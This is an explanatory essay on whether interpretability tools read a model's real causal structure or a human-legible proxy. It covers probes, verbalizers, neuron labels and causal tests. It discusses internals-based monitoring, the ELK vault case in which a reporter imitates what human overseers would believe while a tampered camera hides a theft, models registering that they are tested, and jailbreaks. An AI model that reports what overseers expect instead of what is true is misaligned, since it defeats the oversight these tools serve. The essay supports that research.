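# Checking whether an interpreter reads a model's real causal structure or a human-legible proxy

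## What an interpreter does and how it can misread a model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. People design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns. Interpretability research tries to find out what it has learned by examining what happens inside the network while it runs. What happens there is arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and an interpreter translates it into words. The interpreter may be a small statistical classifier, a label attached to one part of the network, a second language model, or a person looking at charts. The network under study is called the target model, and a single statement about it in human terms, such as "this state encodes that the user is Russian", is called a reading.

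Interpreters' readings now inform safety decisions, and the pressure to rely on them is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic wants monitors that inspect a model's internals because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so checking the written reasoning catches less. These monitors depend on accurate readings, but a reading can be wrong even when it is clear and specific.

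### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one position in the text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the process as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation in layer l, and the last activation is the output. Even a modest image model may have 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation.

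Suppose a tiny model has processed a message and its activation is a list of three numbers, a = (2, 1, 3). A direction is another list of the same length, such as d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the entries in pairs and adding the results measures how far the activation extends along the direction: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.0. If a researcher finds that messages from Russian speakers score close to 2 and all other messages score close to 0, the score seems to measure whether the user is Russian.

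The researcher can also change the activation. Subtracting 2.0 × d leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which scores 0 on the meter. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activation. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation or an input made to see what changes downstream.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent within the space of possible activations. A feature in this sense need not mean anything to a human, and deciding whether it does takes separate evidence.

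### Probes, labels and verbalizers

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run many texts through the target model, store the activation from a chosen layer for each text, and label it, for example as "Russian speaker" or "not". The classifier learns weights that separate the two groups. In the simplest and most common kind, the linear probe, those weights are a direction like d above, together with a cut-off. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on texts that they held back from training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer. Researchers choose the concept through the labels, so a probe with the labels "angry" and "calm" will assign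 one of them to every activation, whatever the activation contains.

To label a feature or neuron, the researcher works in the reverse order, starting from a piece of the network and then looking for a name. A neuron is a single hidden unit in one of the network's processing blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how a neuron that fires adds one fixed list of numbers to the activation, scaled by how strongly it fires. Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them hard to name. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* looked for those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock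 of directions while using only a few at a time. The field largely adopted this approach. Some researchers are now returning to neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons can have concise descriptions.

Either way, the name usually comes from a person or a language model that looks at the passages where the unit fires most strongly. Such a name describes when the unit fires but may leave out what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The neuron pushes the output towards the token "John", both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description does not mention John.

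A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. *LatentQA* argues that a probe is limited in what it can capture because it outputs only a number or a single token, whereas a language model can answer open-ended questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no question and pairs a verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the words. The researchers used it on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before the Russian reply began, the verbalizer's text described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone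 had translated into English without translating the replies.

That reading was useful, and nobody had thought to build a probe for it. But the freedom to report things nobody looked for also lets a verbalizer make things up. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the text, but rereading can't expose an invented claim about the model's internal reasoning.

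### Information that is present and information the model uses

Suppose the later layers of the tiny model with the activation (2, 1, 3) choose the reply's language based only on the third number. The reply is in Russian if that number is above 1.5 and in English otherwise. In all the messages the researcher collected, the third number happened to be high whenever the score along d was high. Removing the activation's component along d gives (0.8, −0.6, 3). The score drops to 0, but the reply is still in Russian. Setting the third number of the original activation to 0 instead gives (2, 1, 0). The score stays at 2.0, but the reply switches to English. A probe can recover the user's language from the score along d, but the model does not use that information because nothing in its later layers depends on the score.

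Probes can also recover information that a real network doesn't use, and miss information that it does. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. The model divides a picture into patches and keeps one activation for each patch, plus one more, the CLS token, that gathers information for the final answer. To find out which activations the model relied on, they used activation patching, which here meant copying an activation from a run on one picture into the same place in a run on another picture with a different number of shapes. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the patches that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches across left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying one across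 could flip the answer from 1 to 2 or back. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but the token only began to control the answer in the last ones. These results show that both kinds of mismatch can occur, but they come from one small model on artificial pictures, so they are weak evidence about how often either occurs in a large language model.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides evidence from language models as well. It started with a probe that tells true statements from false ones, broke the probe's direction down into sparse-autoencoder features, and deleted sets of those features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. How closely a feature aligned with the probe was a poor guide to whether it affected behaviour. Deleting features chosen by both alignment and activity flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often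 as deleting features chosen by alignment alone.

Without an intervention, a larger dataset or a more accurate probe can't establish that an activation causes a model's behavior. Joshi and colleagues explain why, using refusal as their example. Suppose that an activation h predicts very well whether a model will refuse a request. Perhaps h drives the refusal, or perhaps an earlier layer encodes a different concept that shapes both, and h has no effect on the refusal. Both possibilities produce the same correlation, and more data of the same kind only makes the estimate of that correlation more precise. Observation yields p(y | h), the chance of refusal y among cases where h happened to take a certain value. An intervention yields p(y | do(h := h′)), the chance of refusal when the researcher forces h to the value h′. Forcing the value stops the earlier concept from affecting h, so if refusals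 still change along with h, the influence has to run through h.

### Three ways a reading can be confidently wrong

**The interpreter tracks a correlate.** A company trains a probe for "the user is angry" on its archive of complaints, where angry customers tend to type in capitals. The probe reaches 97% accuracy on complaints it wasn't trained on. Then a cheerful user writes HAPPY BIRTHDAY, and the probe classifies the message as angry with near certainty. The target model, however, softens its tone in response to insults, regardless of capitalization. Capital letters are a proxy, a quantity that matches the named concept on the data examined but is not what the target model uses. The accuracy test didn't reveal the problem because its complaints came from the same archive, where anger and capitals tended to occur together.

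**The interpreter supplies the answer from its own knowledge.** Suppose a small target model processes the name of an obscure Norwegian composer, and its training taught it only how the name is spelled. A larger verbalizer recovers the name from the activation and writes that the model is recalling the composer's student years in Leipzig. The composer did study there, but the verbalizer supplied that fact, which the target model never learned. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that this happens often in a controlled test. It also found that a verbalizer can score well on common benchmarks without access to the target model's internals, provided that the two models have similar knowledge. A verbalizer's accuracy about the world is therefore weak evidence that it has read anything from the target model. Being able to rebuild the activation from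 the verbalizer's words doesn't help much either, because a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

**The model has no counterpart of the concept.** A target model might have an internal category for any sentence whose literal content clashes with its surroundings, including sarcasm, typing errors, mistranslated menus and lines from absurdist plays. A person labelling this feature looks at the twenty passages that activate it most strongly, finds mostly sarcastic hotel reviews, and writes "sarcasm". Better training data might have helped the anger probe, because there was something for it to find. This model has no representation of sarcasm, so no amount of data will reveal one. This is ontological mismatch, in which the model's categories do not line up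 with human ones. Joshi and colleagues warn that people's habit of finding familiar patterns can lead them to project concepts onto "alien" structure, and they cite a precedent from topic modelling, where people gave meaningful-sounding labels to arbitrary clusters.

In all three examples, the interpreter cannot detect its own mistake. The probe's near certainty reflects its training labels, and the verbalizer's sentence would have been just as fluent if it had been right.

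### Two meanings of calibration

The obvious remedy is to ask for calibrated interpreters, but the word has two meanings and they call for different work.

Calibrating an instrument means testing it on cases with a known answer, including cases where it should find nothing. A kitchen scale that shows 300 grams with an empty pan is obviously wrong, but errors in measurements on networks are harder to notice. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures in which a broken measurement returned a plausible number instead of an error. In one of them, a standard method for calculating how much a single component contributes to an activation gave about three times the true value on one family of models.

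Confidence calibration is the agreement between an interpreter's stated confidence and how often its readings pass the test. If a verbalizer labels a hundred readings "90% sure", about ninety should pass. If only sixty do, it is overconfident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalizers they trained to answer questions "hallucinate confidently". On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one invented an unrelated rationale about how memorable a brand name was.

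To estimate how often a model registers that it is being tested, the same researchers count the transcripts in which the verbalizer's text mentions it. They caution that a result of 20% does not mean the model is 20% confident it is being tested, and they treat the figure as useful mainly for comparing one test with another.

Measuring an interpreter's calibration also requires a reliable test. Calibration compares the interpreter's confidence with how often its claims pass the test, so if the test passes everything, an interpreter that is always certain will look perfectly calibrated.

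### When a misreading becomes a failed prediction

Interventions can test whether an interpreter's reading of a model is wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a compact version of this test, called agreement. The explanation must yield a predicted change in the model's output before anyone runs the intervention. The observed change must then match the predicted one to within a tolerance fixed in advance. A result outside the tolerance is a predictive failure.

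Huang and Chang gave the counting model a picture with three shapes and a version with only a rectangle left, for which the answer was 1. Suppose someone reads the rectangle's middle-layer activation as holding the total count. Copying that activation from the three-shape run into the one-shape run should then change the answer to 3, but the answer rose only to 2. The activation clearly affects the model's answer, but the reading is wrong, or at best overstates what the activation holds.

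Other results are harder to score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", their verbalizer's text indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited that text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the second line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and whether that counts as a pass depends on what the author of the reading had predicted from it beforehand.

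Some misreadings may produce no failure at all. If an edit meant to remove anger from an activation also removes the model's information about insults, the model's tone will change just as the anger probe's owner predicted, and the test won't reveal that the reading was faulty. Anyone deciding whether to trust a reading therefore needs to know when a misreading would lead to a failed prediction.

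## Why human concepts may not fit a model's representations

A misreading is hardest to catch when the interpreter gives the right answer in every case that a person can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described such a situation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their deliberately worst-case method, a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest interpreter, and a "breaker" wins by describing one coherent world, however unlikely, in which that training fails. Their argument therefore shows that this failure is possible but leaves open how common it is.

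### The guarded diamond

An AI system operates the doors and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in footage from the vault's camera and a proposed plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans that lead to videos they like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief put up a screen that keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The predictor can get that video right only if its activations somehow reflect the screen, so the network contains the information people need even though the video hides it.

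The owners train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's activations. The reporter is an interpreter, and the predictor is its target model. The owners train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will keep answering correctly on harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that people and the predictor each track the world with a web of linked variables, but use different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's by searching the points for the diamond and looking up which of the person's values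 covers that place. A human simulator instead uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera, then takes it | No | No | No | No |
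| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The owners can train on every kind of case except the undetectable theft, and the two reporters do equally well on all of those cases. Let x be a case, s(x) the predictor's activations, o(x) the video and actions a person can see, and H(o(x)) the person's answer. The direct translator outputs T(s(x)), and the human simulator outputs H(o(x)). A person wrote the training labels after watching the video, so the labels are also H(o(x)), and the simulator matches all of them. The translator matches them wherever the person was right, and the owners picked cases where people are right. Neither reporter makes an error, so both have the same training loss, the score that training tries to reduce.

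Testing accuracy on held-out labelled cases doesn't distinguish the two reporters, because both match those labels too. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, the simulator copies those mistakes and scores perfectly, while the translator loses points on them.

Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to make training favour a reporter that translates the predictor's variables into human terms over one that simulates a human onlooker. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that onlookers would miss, and then label the case truthfully. That penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that imitates an onlooker who thinks of every trick a human could devise. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows. Training could also favour simpler reporters, but this may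 stop helping as predictors grow. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, and that model stays the same size. A translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables, but the dictionary may grow with the predictor until honest translation becomes the more complicated option. They were more hopeful about penalising computing time and comparing answers across many inputs, although a bad reporter might still learn to look consistent on the checks that people can apply.

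The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds. In both worlds the camera shows a safe diamond, but in one of them someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The simulator must give the same answer for both, because its answer depends only on what a person would see, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. This resembles an intervention, since it changes what is true while holding fixed what a person sees. It doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because a reporter could also base its answers on some irrelevant difference between the two worlds.

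Christiano and colleagues think the mismatch is unlikely to be as simple as a machine representing atoms where people think of objects. They worry more about messy differences that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all. They also allow that language models may mostly use human concepts. Their argument can't establish whether models do, but experiments on real networks might.

### Concepts that people may lack

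Chess provides the best candidates for concepts that a machine has and people don't. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for ideas that human players don't have, using a method that didn't require anyone to name a concept. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had examined and rejected. They then looked for a direction v along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step t, so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours directions with few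 nonzero entries.

Two steps then filtered out most of the directions. A teaching step, which used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, removed 97.6% of them. A novelty step removed 27.1% of the remainder, because activations from AlphaZero's own games didn't consistently rebuild those directions better than activations from human games did. The novelty step deserves some caution because it measures which parts of AlphaZero's network human games bring into use, and a grandmaster could have an idea but seldom get to play it.

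Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried puzzles that exemplified the concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and 24 of 51 afterwards. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) break the results down by concept in the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The researchers call this a proof of concept and concede that the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves in general. Training the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games gave them a comparison that could reveal such an effect, but they had no similar comparison for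 the grandmasters.

The researchers' trouble naming the concepts may matter more than the scores to anyone who relies on interpreters. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's bishop move provokes Black into advancing a pawn, which leaves a weakness that later lets White give up the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. The researchers describe parts of the concept in familiar terms, such as better piece placement, and link it to the established idea of space. They also warn that it is difficult to label such concepts "without oversimplifying them". An interpreter with an ordinary chess vocabulary might well label the direction "space", and the label would fit often enough to seem correct.

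Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose to deal with this by coining new words. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI network whose activation tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. They state that they are assuming human and machine concepts differ, so their argument isn't evidence for that difference.

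A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), did produce some evidence. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent the word until using it in a request produced a single-sentence answer. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer" in ordinary prompts, and Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would understand "lack" as a request to be brief, but brevity is itself a human concept. The experiment therefore found an odd link between a word and a familiar idea, which is a milder mismatch than the one in the vault.

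*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that researchers have to choose their variables before they can ask what causes what, and that no causal method makes that choice for them. This difficulty would remain even if a model's concepts were close to human ones. The paper borrows an example from epidemiology, the question "does obesity cause death?", which has no definite answer until someone specifies what would change a person's weight and over what period. Similarly, whether a component makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful and on how the researcher alters the component. An experiment can reject hypotheses about the variables the researcher chose but reveals nothing about those nobody considered, so a mismatch between human concepts and the model's could go unnoticed. This gives no reason to think that mismatches are common.

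### Reasons to expect a fit

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners arrive at roughly the same concepts because the world favours certain ways of dividing it up. For instance, anything that has to predict a forest would benefit from a category for trees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) argues that if the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a reliable and fairly short translation into a strong AI's internal terms. If it fails badly, he writes, interpretability offers "at best, some weak correlative heuristics which won't generalize well". Wentworth assigns a probability of perhaps 10–20% to this pessimistic view, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

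Yudkowsky replied that the fit depends on the kind of concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct representation of electrons in an AI, because electrons belong to the outside world and help to predict it. He expects a poorer match for concepts about possible actions, and the poorest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example is "easy to understand", a category that a machine with nothing like effort might not have. Another commenter objected that a system that predicts people well would need to represent their values fairly explicitly, because people act on them. Neither side offered a measurement, but Yudkowsky's ordering suggests that probes for physical facts should fail less often than probes for something like helpfulness.

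AlphaZero also provides evidence for a fit. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have copied these concepts. Recovering a concept doesn't prove that the network uses it, as the shape-counting model showed. Still, the result is what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, at least in a small world with fixed rules. It is also compatible with what the grandmasters saw, because a network could share most of a chess player's concepts and still combine them into plans that the player has no word for. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity.

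Separately trained small language models learn largely the same sparse features, a sign that networks converge on each other. Some people extrapolate from the progress of larger models and expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disagree. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response for reasons nobody can follow. They also argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap because they will do things people don't know how to do, though this is a prediction, not a measurement. The "lack" experiment gives a more concrete reason for caution, because the word works on two models and would puzzle most people. Google built both models, so similar training may explain the match, but the result still shows that agreement between models needn't extend to people.

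### What a count of legible neurons measures

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the most optimistic evidence. Its preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as "neuron poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to the networks themselves.

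The first researchers to study the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata also suggests that neurons that seem to do several unrelated things start by detecting one thing and pick up related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Concepts also get finer as networks get larger. A small image network may have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has neurons for many specific kinds of car. This account makes a network look less alien, but it also means that a label that fits one network may be too coarse or too fine for another.

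Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so a similarly small number of neurons can account for a computation. A small set of units is easier to study, but its size doesn't show whether any of the units match a human concept.

A legible description can also miss part of what a neuron does. The audits count how often a reader can write one coherent description of what activates a neuron, and a reader could easily write one for the "sarcasm" feature that also fires on mistranslated menus. Like the neuron that promotes "John", Cammarata's Titanic neuron does more than its label suggests. It also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. When its activations seemed unrelated, the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come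 next. The labelling tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. The label "Titanic" is easy to write and fits the strongest examples, but someone who relied on it might not expect the model to get worse at predicting "boat" when the neuron is switched off. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

A description that predicts something is better evidence of fit than one that merely sounds right. Tigges and colleagues, also writing for Goodfire, report that automated descriptions predict when neurons fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both pieces, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and whether the explanations would hold in unfamiliar situations, such as gibberish, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and prompts whose pattern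 the model has to learn on the spot. testingthewaters also proposes, as a baseline, that an explanation should reveal more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. Many labels might not meet this baseline, because someone reading a text about the Titanic can already see what its topic is.

An unexplained neuron may track a single concept that people lack. A reader's comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who has never heard of entropy and finds a unit that tracks it. The unit's activation rises when two separate gases mix, and also on other occasions that seem to have nothing in common, so this person concludes that the unit has several unrelated functions. If a model has concepts that people lack, they would tend to turn up among the neurons that an audit fails to explain or those it gives a nearby human label, so a high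 legibility score can't rule them out.

### Whether the worry can be tested

A sceptic can object that none of this is testable, because every check requires someone to describe an intervention and recognise its result using human concepts. If a model's categories really were alien, the researcher would only be comparing one human description with another. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* raises this objection, asking whether any procedure can validate an intervention without a person judging what the result means. It describes much current practice as "vibes dressed up as formalism".

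As a modest remedy, it proposes that researchers define each variable in plain language, have a language model judge whether a text exhibits it, check those judgements by hand, and publish the labelling procedure with the code. Someone who disagrees with a definition can then audit a hundred samples and propose a better one. The choice of variables remains subjective, but others can reproduce and contest it, and experiments can refute at least a small part of what it implies.

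A more direct reply is that a wrong translation must lead to a wrong prediction somewhere. A reading, together with an account of how the model uses what it names, implies a result for every input and every intervention. If a reading were wrong but all of those results matched, including the ones nobody will ever test, it would be hard to explain what the reading gets wrong. If some result would differ, the mistake has a consequence, which people may be able to recognise without having the model's concept. For example, people can record the number of sentences in a reply, the next word or a chess move without knowing what the network represents.

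Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used a check of this kind, called plug-in evaluation. They replaced a new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. When the new word meant using "like" a lot, the word reproduced the full effect of the training examples, but the description reproduced only 32% of it. When the new word meant single-sentence answers, the word and the description both reproduced 98%. The test could therefore detect when a description had lost some of the word's effect. "Lack" also passed the test, though a human judging plausibility would have rejected it.

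It may be possible to detect a problem without identifying what it is. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and addresses only how to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. The idea is to notice when the model's mechanism departs from normal, which doesn't require fully translating its variables into human concepts.

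The reply implies that a wrong reading fails somewhere, but not that anyone will find the failure. People choose test inputs using the concepts they have. Someone who believes that a feature means sarcasm will test it on sarcastic and sincere reviews, and may never think to try a mistranslated menu. In the vault example, the two reporters disagree only when a person can't tell what happened, so people might not discover the failure until someone opens the door and finds the pedestal empty. Even a researcher who could run every intervention would face formal limits on what interventions can identify.

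Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict their problem to questions about things in the outside world whose effects people roughly understand, so that an answer can be compared with a fact, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. A reading such as "the model finds this request easy to understand" has no such fact to compare it with, and the only evidence for or against it is what the model does next. If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, the mismatch between human concepts and the model's representations should also be worst for these readings.

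## Turning a reading into a prediction that can fail

A wrong reading leads to a wrong prediction somewhere if it is precise enough to predict anything, but many readings are too vague. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI published labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that nobody can tell whether this includes question marks. A defender of the label can reply that question marks end sentences if the neuron fires on one, or that the label specified periods if it doesn't. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to refute for the same reason.

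### Writing the test before running it

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a claim about a model's internals can be refuted only if there is a stable causal unit, intervening on it has predictable effects, and the criteria for success or failure are clear. Suppose the reading is "this state encodes that the user's first language is Russian", and a researcher has a set of English messages that the target model answers in Russian. Before editing any activation, the researcher could write down the following test, whose details and figures are invented.

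| Part of the test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | How much the direction d at layer 20 contributes to the model's choice of Russian for its reply |
| Intervention | Remove the activation's component along d at the last token of the message |
| Outcome | Whether a language-detection program classifies the reply as English |
| Expected size | The reply flips to English in 80% of trials |
| Rival reading | d tracks mentions of Russian places, one cue among several, so the reply flips in 30% of trials |

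Statisticians call the claimed quantity an estimand, which Joshi and colleagues define as the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. A probe's accuracy is one estimand, and the change in the model's replies after an edit is another. A sentence like "layer 20 encodes the user's language" could refer to either, but measuring one doesn't estimate the other. The entry for the intervention has to be just as specific, because different ways of editing the same direction can give different results.

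The expected size is usually the hardest entry to fill in, since a reading in words rarely implies a figure like 80%. The researcher might get one from a trial run on separate messages, or settle for a minimum effect that would count as a pass. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small networks, explains that setting the number before the analysis stops an author from quietly weakening a failed claim to fit the data. It credits this practice with several of its most useful results, including the finding that attribution patching, a quick estimate of what activation patching would do, ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. A sensible minimum also depends on how large an effect would appear by chance, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with randomised weights.

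Researchers can easily leave out the rival reading and then run a test that every plausible reading would pass. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" therefore make the same prediction for every sentence in the data, but only the "doctors" reading implies that the model infers gender from a profession. The two readings make different predictions for a sentence about a male nurse, but a researcher would think to try such a sentence only after writing both readings down.

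### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to their refusal example, in which h is an activation and y is refusal.

Association, p(y | h), supports only the claim that refusal (y) can be decoded from the layer's activations (h). Intervention, p(y | do(h := h′)), is the probability of refusal when we set those activations to h′. If this differs from the normal refusal rate, editing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. The model may still produce refusals in other ways, and the edit may fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training.

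A counterfactual question concerns a single past event. Suppose the model received the prompt x₀, had the internal state h₀ and complied with a harmful request. The counterfactual question is which value of h would have made it refuse on that occasion. If an edit raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60% across many prompts, we still don't know whether it would have made the model refuse x₀.

Joshi and colleagues use another example to explain Pearl's method for answering such questions. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have output if layer 5's activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first infers from the recorded run what else determined the answer. The second step is to swap in the Colosseum activation, and the third is to run the model forward while holding the inferred factors fixed. Standard activation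 patching performs only the second step.

Researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt, which nobody can do with a patient in a drug trial. If they set the numbers in layer 5 to particular values, the rerun shows what this network would have output with those values. It doesn't show what the model would have done if it had not classified the user as a Russian speaker, because that also depends on which other parts of its state would have been different. Readings in human terms usually raise the second kind of question, which is harder to answer.

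Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and placed each on the ladder twice, once for what its method can establish and once for what its wording asserts. For methods, linear probing counted as association and activation patching as intervention. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording ranked above the method in 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%). Most of these gaps were a single rung, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the" circuit, which implies that no other circuit could produce the same behavior.

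Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84% of the claims needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified all the claims independently. Their agreement about wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34% of the claims, Opus 4.5 in 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt, and Mistral Large in 66%. The models also learned from much the same literature, so they may share a bias even where they agree.

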